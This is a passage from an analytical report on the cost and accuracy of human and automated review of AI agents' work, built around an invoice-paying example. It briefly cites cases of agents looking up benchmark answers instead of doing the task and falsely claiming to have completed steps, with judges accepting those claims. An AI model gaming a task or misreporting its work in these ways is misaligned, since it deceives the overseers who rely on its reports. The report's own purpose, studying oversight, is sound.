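One expert can probably review an agent's work in less time than it takes to do the task, but the saving is modest. Pisupati and colleagues give an example in which checking seems to take longer than the work. They expect an experienced engineer to need about an hour for a task in a well-known set of programming problems, and put annotating an agent's trace of such a task at about two hours. The two-hour figure comes from TRAIL and includes all four review rounds. A single annotator took 40 minutes to label every error, and a reviewer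 who only has to accept or reject the work can stop at the first serious one.

### When it is still worth paying

Full review makes economic sense when the work takes far longer than the check. If an analysis would take an expert two days and checking the agent's version takes an hour, the company can check every run and still save most of the expert's time. Good records make checking faster. Lotz and Wenzel describe a system for cancer doctors in which the agent links each intermediate step to a named source, so a doctor can check one step without reconstructing the model's whole line of reasoning.

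Expert review of every run can also be worth the money when errors are expensive. In the invoice example, 200 of the 10,000 runs contain a fault, so the company spends about $833 on review for each faulty run, or about $1,111 for each fault caught if experts catch three-quarters of them. Most invoice faults cost far less than that, but four unrecoverable overpayments of $43,200 each would cost more than a month of full review. Review can prevent those losses only if the expert reads the run before the money is sent. For an agent that pays small invoices to regular suppliers, who will usually return an overpayment, $167,000 a month is hard to justify. A hospital whose agent recommends cancer treatment could reasonably decide that full review is worth the cost.

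Material that an agent will reuse is worth reading in full, even when single runs are not. An expert with a spreadsheet can check 50 memory notes in an hour, which costs $100 in the example, and the agent uses the corrected notes in every later run. This works as long as the notes stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an assistant that keeps learning after deployment could produce thousands of entries a day. Even at 8.4 seconds each, an expert would need seven hours to check 3,000 entries.

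A company with a new agent has another reason to review every run at first, because it does not yet know how often or how the agent fails. Reviewing the first 200 invoice runs would take about 33 hours and cost $3,333. If 2% of runs are faulty, those 200 would contain about four faults, enough to reveal a problem but too few to show every kind of error the company will encounter.

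## The case for checking samples and flagged runs

Once an expert has read the first 200 invoice runs, the company knows roughly how often its agent fails. If 2% of runs contain a fault, an expert who goes on to read all 10,000 spends nearly all of that time on runs with nothing wrong. People who favour selective checking conclude that expert attention is too scarce to spread evenly. They would have experts read a random sample to measure how often the agent goes wrong, and then read the runs that software has marked as suspicious to find and correct individual errors. Experts need both sets because a random sample would consist mostly of runs with nothing wrong, and the suspicious runs can't give a fair measurement because they aren't chosen at random.

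### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a share p of all runs is faulty. A run picked at random is correct with probability 1 − p, and n such runs are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. To show that the error rate is below p, the company needs a sample so large that finding no faults in it would be surprising at that rate. By the usual convention, "surprising" means a probability of 5% or less:

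(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 299 runs for an error rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same answer.

The strongest argument for sampling is that the sample size barely changes with the month's volume. The formula does not include volume because it treats the supply of runs as endless. Adjusting for a real month's supply lowers the sample slightly, to 294 runs out of 10,000 or 298 out of 100,000. If the company grows from 10,000 invoices a month to 100,000, the cost of full review rises from $167,000 to $1.67 million, while the sample still costs about $5,000.

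Experts miss some errors, however, which makes the sample look cleaner than it is. If an expert notices a faulty run with probability s, they will find a fault in a random run with probability ps, so ps replaces p in the formula. If s is 65%, the required sample grows from 299 runs to 460. The last column of the table assumes 10 minutes per run and $100 an hour, as in the invoice example.

| Error rate to rule out | Runs needed if experts catch every fault | Runs needed if experts catch 65% | Cost at 65% |
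|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 229 | $3,800 |
| 1% | 299 | 460 | $7,700 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 921 | $15,400 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,608 | $76,800 |

This correction assumes that experts miss faults at random. If they always overlook one kind, such as an agent's failure to search for earlier payments, then s is zero for that kind and no sample is large enough to reveal it.

Good agents can also fail the test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% meets a 1% target, but only about 22% of samples of 299 runs would contain no faults. A company that wants to allow one fault in the sample needs 473 runs. An agent that fails in 2% of runs would produce about six faults in 299, which is consistent with any true rate from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The company could conclude that the agent isn't nearly perfect, but not whether it has got slightly worse since last month.

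The main limit of sampling is that it corrects few errors. At an error rate of 1%, 100 of the month's 10,000 invoices are faulty, and a sample of 299 contains about three of them. Experts can correct those three, but the other 97 or so go through, and the company knows only that they probably exist.

### When a sample expires

A sample covers one version of the agent and the tasks it received at the time. The company needs a new sample when it changes the model, adds or alters a tool, rewrites the agent's instructions or gives it a different mix of work. If the agent has only ever paid domestic suppliers, the company can't tell from 299 clean runs how well the agent would convert currencies.

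*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which covers 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks, reports that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged address without notice. A company can guard against this by spreading its sample over time. Reading 75 runs a week takes 12.5 hours and adds up to 300 runs in four weeks. An unusual number of faults in one week would stand out.

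After a known change, the earlier weeks no longer count, so the company must either wait four weeks for a new result or read 299 runs at once. If it changes the agent every week and wants fresh evidence each time, it will spend about $20,000 a month on samples. Sampling costs therefore depend much more on how often the agent changes than on how many invoices it pays.

Rare but severe errors need a separate sample. Suppose 50 of the month's invoices are for more than $100,000. A random sample of 299 would include one or two of them, which is too few to learn much about them. An expert could read all 50 in a little over eight hours, for $833.

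Even a complete check afterwards comes too late for actions that nobody can undo. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead automatically, medium-risk actions go ahead with a notice to an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. AWS sells software that enforces such tiers and gives no measurements of how well they work. Still, it makes sense to require a person's approval for the invoice agent's largest payments while letting it search records freely.

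### Flagging suspicious runs

Companies can flag runs with rules, with automated judges or with both. A rule might flag any payment that differs from the invoice, any supplier whose bank details changed in the past week, or any run in which a lookup timed out. Rules are cheap and always give the same result for the same run.

An automated judge can also find problems that no rule covers. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs from four of their benchmarks. They found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task, and agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also found leaked data in one of their own agent set-ups and had to throw out that set-up's results.

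To see how much work flagging creates, suppose that 3% of the month's 10,000 invoice runs are faulty, and that the flagging system catches 85% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly faulty | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| Truly correct | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,225 | 8,775 | 10,000 |

An expert who spends 10 minutes on each of the 1,225 flagged runs needs about 204 hours, at a cost of about $20,400, roughly an eighth of the cost of full review. Only about one in five flagged runs has a real fault, but each fault found still costs only about $80, compared with about $556 if an expert read every run and missed nothing.

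False alarms account for most of those hours, so the expert's workload hardly falls when the agent improves. If only 0.3% of runs were faulty, the same system would still flag about 1,020 runs, which would take the expert about 170 hours to check. About one flag in 40 would point to a faulty run. Halving the false alarm rate in the original example would save much more time, about 81 hours.

The 45 missed faults are among the 8,775 runs that the system did not flag. If experts read only flagged runs, they will never learn how many faults the system misses, and may think it catches everything. They can avoid this by also reading a random sample of unflagged runs, much as the experts on the team in Pan and colleagues' interviews also review some of the agent's high-confidence cases. Reading another 299 runs brings the total to 254 hours, which is 15% of the time full review would take. That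 sample would contain one or two of the 45 missed faults, so experts could use it to estimate how many faults the system misses, but most of those faults would remain unfound.

### How accurate automated judges are

The catch rate and false alarm rate in that example are invented, and the results for real judges vary widely. In April 2025 Lù and colleagues published AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs that six experts had labelled as successful or not. On the runs that two experts labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time. None of the 12 judges tested reached 70% precision, meaning that the experts considered more than 30% of the runs each judge passed to be failures. The benchmarks' own rules had a higher precision of 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful.

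Those precision figures would be higher for a more reliable agent. Most of the agents in AgentRewardBench failed more often than they succeeded, so a judge had many failed runs it could pass by mistake. If an agent were right 97% of the time, the same judge would pass far fewer faulty runs.

The way the judges failed is more worrying, because it could happen with any agent. Lù and colleagues found that a GPT-4o judge often accepted an agent's account of its own work. In one run, the user asked for a box of cereal, the agent put it in the basket without buying it, and the judge reported a purchase. In another, the agent falsely claimed to have applied a search filter, and the judge repeated the claim. Judges were also poor at spotting side effects. When GPT-4o mini flagged a run for a possible side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

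Judges built on newer models do better on ordinary runs but still often disagree with people on difficult ones. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for judges that assess a run in a single model call. On 1,019 human-labelled runs by agents that operate computers and phones, judges using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict as people about 90% of the time. On the 284 hardest runs, agreement fell to between 67% and 70%.

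VeriCUA is a verifier that looks for evidence outside the log. It lists what the task required, then checks each requirement by opening the files, databases and screens that the agent left behind. An agent's statement that it has finished does not count as proof. VeriCUA gives no verdict when there is too little evidence, which happened in 18% to 30% of runs across three test environments. The table below shows the catch rates and false alarm rates that the published results imply if a company sends an expert both the undecided runs and the runs that VeriCUA marked as failed. The last two columns apply these rates to the invoice example with 3% faulty runs.

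| Test environment | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Runs flagged out of 10,000 | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps (AndroidWorld) | 92% | 12% | 1,450 | 242 |
| Desktop programs (OSWorld) | 86% | 29% | 3,040 | 507 |
| Scientific software (ScienceBoard) | 95% | 40% | 4,160 | 694 |

The 85% catch rate in the invoice example therefore looks achievable, but the 10% false alarm rate looks optimistic. A simpler judge given only the final screenshot did worse, catching 72% to 85% of failures with false alarm rates of 25% to 40%.

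These figures may be too low or too high. The benchmarks' own programs supplied the reference labels, and Sun and colleagues believe those programs were wrong about 18 of the 28 OSWorld runs that VeriCUA seemed to have passed by mistake. If so, its real catch rate there is higher than 86%. But agents failed at more than half of the OSWorld tasks and three-quarters of the ScienceBoard tasks, and failures that common may well be easier to spot than the occasional failures of an agent that is nearly always right.

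Gathering more evidence also helps less than the table suggests when the verifier has only a recording to work from. On the 1,019 recorded runs, VeriCUA agreed with people 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a single-call judge using the same model. But on the hard runs, VeriCUA's agreement was much higher, at 70.4% against 57.0%. A company whose judge can query the payment system directly should expect more benefit from gathering evidence than one whose judge only reads traces.

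When errors are rare, most of the flags raised by even a good checker are false alarms. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested software checkers that look for fabricated or incorrect details in academic references. This is a narrower job than checking an agent's run, but both involve finding a few faults among many correct items. The checkers' false alarm rates ranged from about 4% to 70%. When 2% of references are faulty, one in every six to ten flags from the best checkers is a real error, compared with fewer than one in 35 from the worst.

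Giving the model tools did not solve this. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could look up references in databases, its false alarm rate more than tripled, because it tended to flag a paper as soon as one database had no record of it. An invoice judge could make the same mistake if it treated a missing delivery record as proof that the goods never arrived.

Kim and colleagues got much better results by splitting the work. A rule-based program settled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model. Together they caught 99% of faulty references, with a false alarm rate of just under 4%. If 2% of references were faulty, about one flag in three would be a real error. The team developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they present these results as an upper bound. The same split should still suit invoices, where rules can check the amounts and a language model can assess the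 delivery notes and unusual contract terms.

### Whether judges can point to the faulty step

An expert can deal with a flag faster if it shows where to look. Deshpande and colleagues (2025) measured how well judges do this on TRAIL, using a joint score that gives credit only when a judge identifies both the right step and the right kind of error. The best judge they tested scored 11%. Later that year, *AgentCompass*, which uses several stages of analysis, reached 24% on the research traces but only 5% on the much longer programming traces.

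Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, report a large improvement, to 62% on research traces and 64% on programming traces. Their system has GPT-5.4 assess each step separately, then checks the whole run for problems such as repeated calls. When they gave GPT-5.4 an entire trace at once, it scored 15% on research traces and 1% on programming traces, and some traces were too long for it to read. They conclude that how a judge goes through a trace matters more than which model it uses.

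The direction of that result is believable, but the size of the jump is hard to interpret. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, an evaluation vendor, and their joint score is the share of a system's reported errors that match a human label. A system can score well on this measure while missing many errors, so the result does not show that judges now find 60% of the errors in TRAIL. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses the same name for a different measure, the share of human-labelled errors that a system finds. The labels also have faults. In one trace, annotators attributed the same malformed call sometimes to the model's step and sometimes to the tool's.

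Other recent work on locating errors is less encouraging. The best method in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) identified the critical faulty step in about 34% of long runs, averaged over seven sets of tasks. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a GPT-4o judge never identified the exact step on TRAIL's traces, and came within two steps on only 18% of them. Always guessing the middle step found the exact one more often. The test was harsh, since GPT-4o is an old model and was given only each step's name, status and attributes. These results matter little for a run of eight calls, because an expert can read all eight in ten minutes. In a long run, the step a judge picks is a reasonable place to start reading, but the judge is too unreliable for a checker to read only that step.

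### Checking the judge against people

A company can't assume that published accuracy figures apply to its own runs, so it has to compare its judge's verdicts with human verdicts on those runs. The number of human verdicts it needs depends on what it wants to know. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 for each condition under comparison, on items chosen at random, with separate data for tuning the judge. Thirty per condition is enough only for a rough comparison.

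To estimate an error rate from a judge's verdicts, the company also has to correct for the judge's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build on a formula that medical statisticians have used since the 1970s. In terms of faults, it reads:

true fault rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the invoice example, the system flags 12.25% of runs, so the true failure rate is (12.25 − 10) / (85 − 10), or 3%. Someone who counted every flag as a failure would think the agent fails about four times as often as it does.

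Lee and colleagues give an example in which the judge passes only 30% of answers and about 200 human labels are enough to produce a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide is useless for an agent with a fault rate of 3%, and narrowing it takes many more labels because the estimate is so sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the invoice system's false alarm rate were really 11% instead of 10%, the formula would give a fault rate of 1.7%.

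By the same formula, estimating the fault rate to within one percentage point would take about 5,800 human-labelled correct runs. An expert who ignored the judge and read a random sample could get the same precision from about 1,120 runs. When faults are rare, a judge like this one is useful for finding them but gives a poor estimate of how common they are, so the company should measure its error rate with a plain random sample.

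Measuring the judge's catch rate requires faulty runs, which are hard to collect when the agent is good. About 50 are enough to measure a catch rate near 85% to within 10 points, and about 200 to within 5. At a fault rate of 3%, an expert would have to read nearly 1,700 random runs to find 50 faulty ones. In an example from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a natural sample of 100 items from a system with a 2% defect rate contains two defects, so a single miss moves the measured catch rate by 50 points. Jarmak instead suggests taking 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items, then weighting the results by how common each type is.

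The company could take the faulty runs from past complaints and audits, or have experts plant errors in copies of good runs. It should not take them only from runs the judge flagged, because the judge's measured catch rate would then be 100%.

The weighting can change the answer substantially. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), people reviewed 450 answers to data-analysis questions, half of which a judge had passed and half of which it had failed. They found that the judge had passed 22 wrong answers and failed nine right ones, so it caught 216 of the 238 wrong answers in the sample, or 91%. If the judge normally passes 90% of answers, and its passes and failures are wrong as often as they were in the sample, its catch rate would be only about 52%, because nearly half of the wrong answers would be among the many it passes.

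High overall agreement with people, like high overall accuracy, can hide missed faults. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), models checked pairs of sentences written to test grammar. They agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the pairs but found only 9% to 20% of the faulty ones, compared with 47% for a single person.

A company can save some expert time by choosing carefully which runs to label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes that the judge rate every item and people rate a subset, with more of the human ratings going to the kinds of item where the judge's rating is a poor predictor of a person's. For the invoice agent, people would probably label few of the runs that involve a simple fixed price and many of those that involve partial deliveries.

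A judge's test results go out of date, as an agent's do. In the HALLMARK tests, Claude Opus 4.7's false alarm rate was about 7% in May 2026 and 15% in September. Rewording the instructions alone shifted a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. If the invoice system's rate rose from 10% to 20%, experts would spend about 162 more hours a month reading another 970 flags. Rerunning the judge every week on a fixed set of runs that experts have already labelled would reveal such a change without taking any more of their time.

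## The case for cheaper staff working from checklists

Selective checking saves expert time by leaving most runs unread. A company can instead save money by having lower-paid staff check every run. An expert spends much of the 10 minutes on an invoice run comparing the payment with the invoice, the invoice with the delivery record, and the payment date with the due date. Knowing which comparisons matter takes experience, but once an expert has written them down, a reviewer paid $25 an hour can do most of the comparing. The expert, who is paid $100 an hour, can then deal with the invoices where something doesn't match.

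chiefmartec makes the same argument by sorting checks according to the expertise and the effort they need. "Did it work?" has a knowable answer and needs little of either, while a pricing exception needs plenty of both. On this view, a marketer may achieve more in one hour of deciding what an agent can promise customers, followed by a look at a sample of results, than by approving every message. The newsletter also concedes that extra time can't always make up for missing expertise, so a slow, careful reviewer is not a substitute for an expert.

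The main objection is that experts know things they can't write down. *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*, an advice page for teams that build AI products, calls handing error analysis to outsiders "usually a big mistake", because people who don't know the field label superficially and no checklist fully captures what an expert knows. But it mainly objects to outsourcing the discovery of errors, which experts still do in the arrangement described here. It accepts outside help with objective, mechanical checks once the company has set the criteria itself. It also gives the example of AnkiHub, which hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate medical content. For invoices, the equivalent would be accounting students, who may be better checklist reviewers than people with no accounting background.

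### Writing the checklist

Experts begin with runs that went wrong. *AI Evals*, a guide based on teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends that an expert read traces and write free-form notes on whatever looks wrong. The expert should concentrate on the first fault in each trace, because later ones often follow from it, then group the notes by kind of failure and count each kind. The guide suggests reading at least 100 varied traces and continuing until new ones reveal no new kinds of failure. It advises against writing a detailed checklist first, because reviewers focused on its items overlook other problems.

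A good agent rarely fails, so the company has to collect most of its failed runs from a trial period, supplier complaints and software flags. Suppose it has 100 failed runs and an expert spends half an hour on each, which costs $5,000. Writing the checklist items and training the reviewers takes another 30 hours, bringing the total cost of the checklist to $8,000. These figures, like all the costs and error rates for the invoice agent, are invented.

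Each item is a yes/no question with the evidence that settles it. Questions about results are usually easier to answer than questions about method. *AI Evals* prefers "Has an appointment been made?" to "Did the tool call succeed?", and recommends showing the confirmation or the changed record on the same screen as the trace. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) offers some support, because in all three of its test settings an automated verifier agreed with people less on whether the agent had worked properly than on whether it had got the right result. The paper attributes this to process being more subjective to judge. Human reviewers may well disagree with each other over process items for the same reason, though the paper compared software with people.

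The reviewer also has to examine the evidence. Jarmak notes that anyone can answer "Have you reviewed this?" by ticking a box, and recommends questions that require a specific piece of evidence. Myers (2026), in *Cheap AI Output Can Still Be Expensive Work. Here's How to Tell*, argues that a reviewer can't meaningfully check a machine when the only account of the case is the machine's own. An invoice reviewer should read the delivery record itself, because the agent's summary may contain the mistake the reviewer is looking for.

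Here is a sample checklist for the invoice agent. A run goes to an expert if the answer to any item is "no" or "can't tell".

| | Item | Evidence to open | Does it need expertise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the payment equal the invoice total? | Invoice, payment record | No |
| 2 | Do the payee and bank account match the supplier record, with no change in the past 30 days? | Payment record, supplier record | No |
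| 3 | Did everything on the invoice arrive? | Invoice, delivery record | Only to settle a partial delivery |
| 4 | Has the company received this invoice only once? | The reviewer's own search by supplier, number and amount | No |
| 5 | Is there exactly one payment, scheduled for the due date? | Invoice, payment record | No |
| 6 | Does the letter give the same amount and date as the payment record? | Letter, payment record | No |
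| 7 | Did the agent leave every other record unchanged? | Log of changes | No |
| 8 | Did every lookup the agent relied on return a result? | Trace, with failed calls highlighted | Some training |
| 9 | Does the invoice match the purchase order? | Invoice, purchase order | Only to judge whether a deposit, credit note or contract term explains a difference |
| 10 | Does everything else about the invoice and the run look normal? | Anything on the screen | Yes, but the reviewer only has to raise the doubt |

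Items 3 and 9 split a hard question in two. Anyone can see that the invoice is for 100 boxes and the delivery record shows 60, but it may take an expert to know that the contract allows the supplier to bill for the rest in advance. Item 4 has the reviewer repeat the duplicate search, which is quicker than reading the trace to check whether the agent did it. Item 10 gives the reviewer a place to report anything unexpected, such as a document that belongs to a different company with the same name.

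Checking ten items in six minutes leaves 36 seconds for each, so the list can't grow into multi-page criteria like those Podivilov and colleagues found exhausting to apply. The sample checklist leaves out needlessly repeated searches, which waste only a little of the company's time.

### Training reviewers and escalating doubtful runs

New reviewers practise on runs whose faults the expert already knows. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment*, an opinion column, recommends case libraries with planted errors. Reviewers should answer alone before comparing answers. *AI Evals* suggests asking which part of the criteria caused each disagreement and what rule would settle the next one, then rewriting the checklist item and relabelling the affected cases. If the reviewers still disagree, the expert decides.

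Simple agreement can make checklist reviewers look more reliable than they are, since two invoice reviewers who ticked "yes" to everything would agree perfectly. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), two people independently reviewed test tasks for agents against a checklist, recording concrete evidence, and gave the same release decision 93.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was only 0.64. Those two figures imply that the pair would have agreed about 81% of the time by chance, presumably because most tasks passed.

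The company should therefore test each reviewer on faulty runs. Testing one reviewer on 30 faulty and 30 correct runs takes six hours and costs $150. That is enough to identify a reviewer who misses nearly every fault, but a measured catch rate of about 60% has a margin of error of 18 percentage points.

A reviewer who escalates a run should give the expert a question to answer as well as a warning. Jarmak recommends that each escalation name the person who decides, the evidence, the possible verdicts, what stays on hold meanwhile and what restarts it. AWS suggests including the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and a history of its actions, with a deadline after which the case passes to a second reviewer or a safe default applies. For the partial delivery, the reviewer might write, "100 boxes billed, 60 delivered. Pay $4,800, pay $2,880 or hold?" The payment stays on hold until the expert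 answers.

Escalations can also arrive all at once. The robotaxi company Waymo told California's utilities regulator that this happened in December, when a power cut put traffic lights out of action. Its cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that a dark junction is safe to cross. Several hours into the power cut, these requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and staff took longer to respond. The invoice company could face a similar surge if a large supplier changed its invoice format. With 500 runs on a working day and 10% of them escalated, experts need 12.5 hours to review them. If the new format made 40% of a day's runs fail a checklist item, they would need 50 hours, or about three days' work for two people.

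### Auditing passed runs and revising the list

A full-time reviewer who spends six minutes on each run checks about 80 runs a day, of which two or three are faulty. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every agent action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, and a checklist scheme sends every run to a reviewer. Experts therefore recheck a random share of the runs that reviewers passed.

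With 10% of runs escalated, reviewers pass 9,000 a month, and a 5% audit covers 450 of them. If reviewers catch 60% of the month's 300 faulty runs, they pass 120, and about six of those fall in the audit. An expert who catches 80% of faults would find about five. This would show that reviewers miss faults but not how many, because five faults found in 450 audits are consistent with anything from about 30 to 230 detectable faults among all 9,000 passed runs. Some teams audit more. *AgentDoG* (2026) presents a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour by AI agents, along with a benchmark of labelled runs. For the benchmark, people spot-checked 20% of the runs on which four language models agreed, and confirmed every verdict they checked. Two experts separately reviewed each run on which the models disagreed, and a third settled disputes.

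Planting known faults in the queue is a much cheaper way to measure the catch rate. The AI company TinyFish recommends this in *Designing review that resists its own collapse*, provided reviewers can't tell the planted items from real work. About 90 faulty runs would be enough to measure a catch rate near 60% to within 10 points, and reading them would cost $225 in reviewer time, compared with $7,500 for the audits. Someone still has to prepare the runs and make sure no real money moves. Planted runs can only contain errors that somebody has thought of, so the company still needs audits to discover new kinds.

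The person who audits an agent should be independent of the person who set it up. Dean Quiambao of the accounting firm Armanino said in CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* that companies should separate the staff who configure AI tools from those who approve the accounting results. A company with only two experts can have one maintain the agent while the other audits.

Experts then revise the checklist. They add an item when an audit finds a fault that no existing item covers, and they reword any item that repeatedly causes correct runs to be sent to them. *AI Evals* adds that people's idea of good work changes as they see more examples, so the criteria need periodic review even if the agent stays the same.

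### What a checked run costs

The cost per run is the sum of four parts:

cost = reviewer time × reviewer's pay
+ escalated share × expert time per escalation × expert's pay
+ audited share × expert time per audit × expert's pay
+ checklist cost ÷ number of runs

| Part | Calculation | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 6 minutes at $25 an hour | $2.50 |
| Escalations | 10% of runs, 15 minutes at $100 an hour | $2.50 |
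| Audits | 5% of the 90% passed, 10 minutes at $100 an hour | $0.75 |
| Total before the checklist | | $5.75 |

Full expert review costs $16.67 a run, so using the checklist saves about $10.92 a run and recovers its $8,000 cost after about 733 runs. A company with 10,000 invoices a month would recover that cost in a few days and then save about $109,000 a month. A company with 100 invoices a month would need more than seven months, and might have changed its agent by then.

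The cheaper scheme also misses more faults. If experts catch 80% of the month's 300 faulty runs, they miss 60. Reviewers who catch 60% miss 120, even if experts confirm every fault the reviewers pass on. The saving disappears if the 60 extra misses cost the company more than about $1,820 each on average, or about $1,980 after allowing for the five or so faults that audits recover. Most of the invoice agent's faults cost much less than this, but three overpayments of $43,200 each would use up the whole month's saving if suppliers refused to return them.

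The result depends heavily on the escalation rate and the reviewers' catch rate. The last three columns show the cost per extra miss above which full expert review becomes the better choice, not counting audits.

| Escalated share | Cost per run | Monthly saving | Limit if reviewers catch 40% | Limit if they catch 60% | Limit if they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.54 | $121,000 | $1,010 | $2,020 | $4,040 |
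| 10% | $5.75 | $109,000 | $910 | $1,820 | $3,640 |
| 20% | $8.17 | $85,000 | $710 | $1,420 | $2,830 |
| 30% | $10.58 | $61,000 | $510 | $1,010 | $2,030 |

At an escalation rate of about 55%, the scheme costs as much as having experts read everything. A company whose suppliers often deliver in parts could easily have a rate of 20% or 30%, because every partial delivery fails item 3. Its expert might then write down the common contract terms so that reviewers can settle those cases themselves.

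Pay matters less. At $50 an hour, the rate for a generalist reviewer of AI search output, the cost per run rises to $8.25, still half the price of full review. Taking 12 minutes per run instead of six has the same effect. Myers advises timing the check on a hard case rather than a polished demonstration, and the six-minute figure would need to be tested that way.

Managers may also want to cut the time allowed for each check. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor who evaluates AI output says a client drastically reduced the time allowed per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Cutting the invoice check to three minutes would save $12,500 a month. But if the catch rate fell from 60% to 50% as a result, reviewers would miss another 30 faulty runs a month, and the cut would lose money if those runs cost more than about $417 each.

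### How the expert's job changes

Experts would spend about 250 hours a month on escalations and 75 on audits, for a total of 325 instead of 1,667. The scheme would need two experts instead of more than ten, alongside six or seven full-time reviewers. The experts would also maintain the checklist, which would add $0.20 to the cost of each run if it took 20 hours a month.

The experts' cases get harder. About 18% of the 1,000 runs that reviewers escalate are faulty, compared with 3% before, and many of the rest are correct but unusual. Jarmak warns that a reviewer who sees only anomalies may lose touch with how the system normally behaves. The idea comes from a 1983 paper on industrial control rooms, and Jarmak calls its use for software agents an analogy. Random audits should help, because the experts also read 450 mostly ordinary runs a month for them.

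Keeping good reviewers may be difficult. The Business Today column says people often see reviewing as a job with limited career value, and recommends a clear path into risk, product or governance roles. At the invoice company, experienced reviewers could take on partial deliveries and, later, escalations. This would also give them some of the practice that junior staff used to get from processing invoices.

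### Who staffs agent review this way

No company appears to have published the checklist, reviewers' pay, escalation rate and catch rate together for human checking of tool-using agents. The closest published staffing plan comes from robotaxis. According to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026), about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. Some work abroad, but a team based only in the United States handles more complex tasks, such as coordinating with emergency services and responding after collisions. All the staff need a driving licence and a check of their driving history. Waymo therefore divides the work by difficulty, but even its general staff can drive, and they answer a car's questions rather than check its finished work. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, employs all its remote assistance specialists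 in the United States.

Outsourcing firms advertise something closer to checklist review. BusinessWorld's *Customer Support Outsourcing Philippines* (2026) describes call centres where AI agents handle predictable requests and Filipino specialists make the decisions that affect compliance and the client's reputation. The article is promotional. It emphasises customer satisfaction and the share of requests the AI settles alone, which don't measure how many of the AI agents' errors the staff catch.

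Salesforce reports that when an agent fails at its customer Asymbl, a manager studies the failed session, looks for patterns and changes the agent's instructions. After one agent produced an inadequate briefing, Asymbl added quality checks to its workflow, along with human and software auditors. This process matches the first and last steps of the checklist arrangement, but the account comes from a vendor's newsroom, and it is unclear whether the human auditors are experts or junior staff.

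A company could hire reviewers quickly. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud customers can hire people to review AI output through recommended vendors such as Cogito and iMerit. Such a workforce can also disappear quickly. Arends reports that in April 2026 the outsourcing firm Sama made more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi redundant after Meta ended a contract. An invoice company that lost its vendor would have to train new reviewers while the agent kept paying invoices.

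The consultancy BCG, in *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough*, advises matching reviewers' qualifications to the complexity of the system they oversee. It says nobody would want an accountant reviewing their medical test results. Supporters of checklists can reply that a clerk can check that the name on a test result matches the patient's. For the invoice agent, the qualifications a reviewer needs vary from item to item.

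### Competition from software

Clearer checklist items are easier to automate. *AI Evals* recommends code wherever an objective rule can identify the failure, and software could handle items 1, 2, 5 and 6 in the sample checklist. If all ten items take equally long, automating those four cuts the reviewer's time to 3.6 minutes and the cost per run to $4.75. Garner Health is a company of nearly 750 people with four accountants. Its finance chief didn't mention cheaper staff when he told CFO Upside that staff need the expertise to know what good work looks like and must then turn that into automated processes.

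Software can also apply written guidelines that call for some judgement. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a project to translate a mathematical reference work into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Auditor agents use guidelines written by people to review the statements that failed a check. They correct simple mistakes, such as a wrong convention, and prepare the hard cases for an expert. Every corrected statement must pass the checks again, and only a person can approve one that fails. Mei and Douglas report that this greatly reduces the expert's work, and that the project completed about 1,000 entries in two person-months.

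Their checks catch most errors but also raise many false alarms. On the project's own test set, they accepted only five of 289 incorrect statements but flagged 45% of the correct ones. An invoice checker with that false alarm rate would flag nearly 4,400 correct runs a month.

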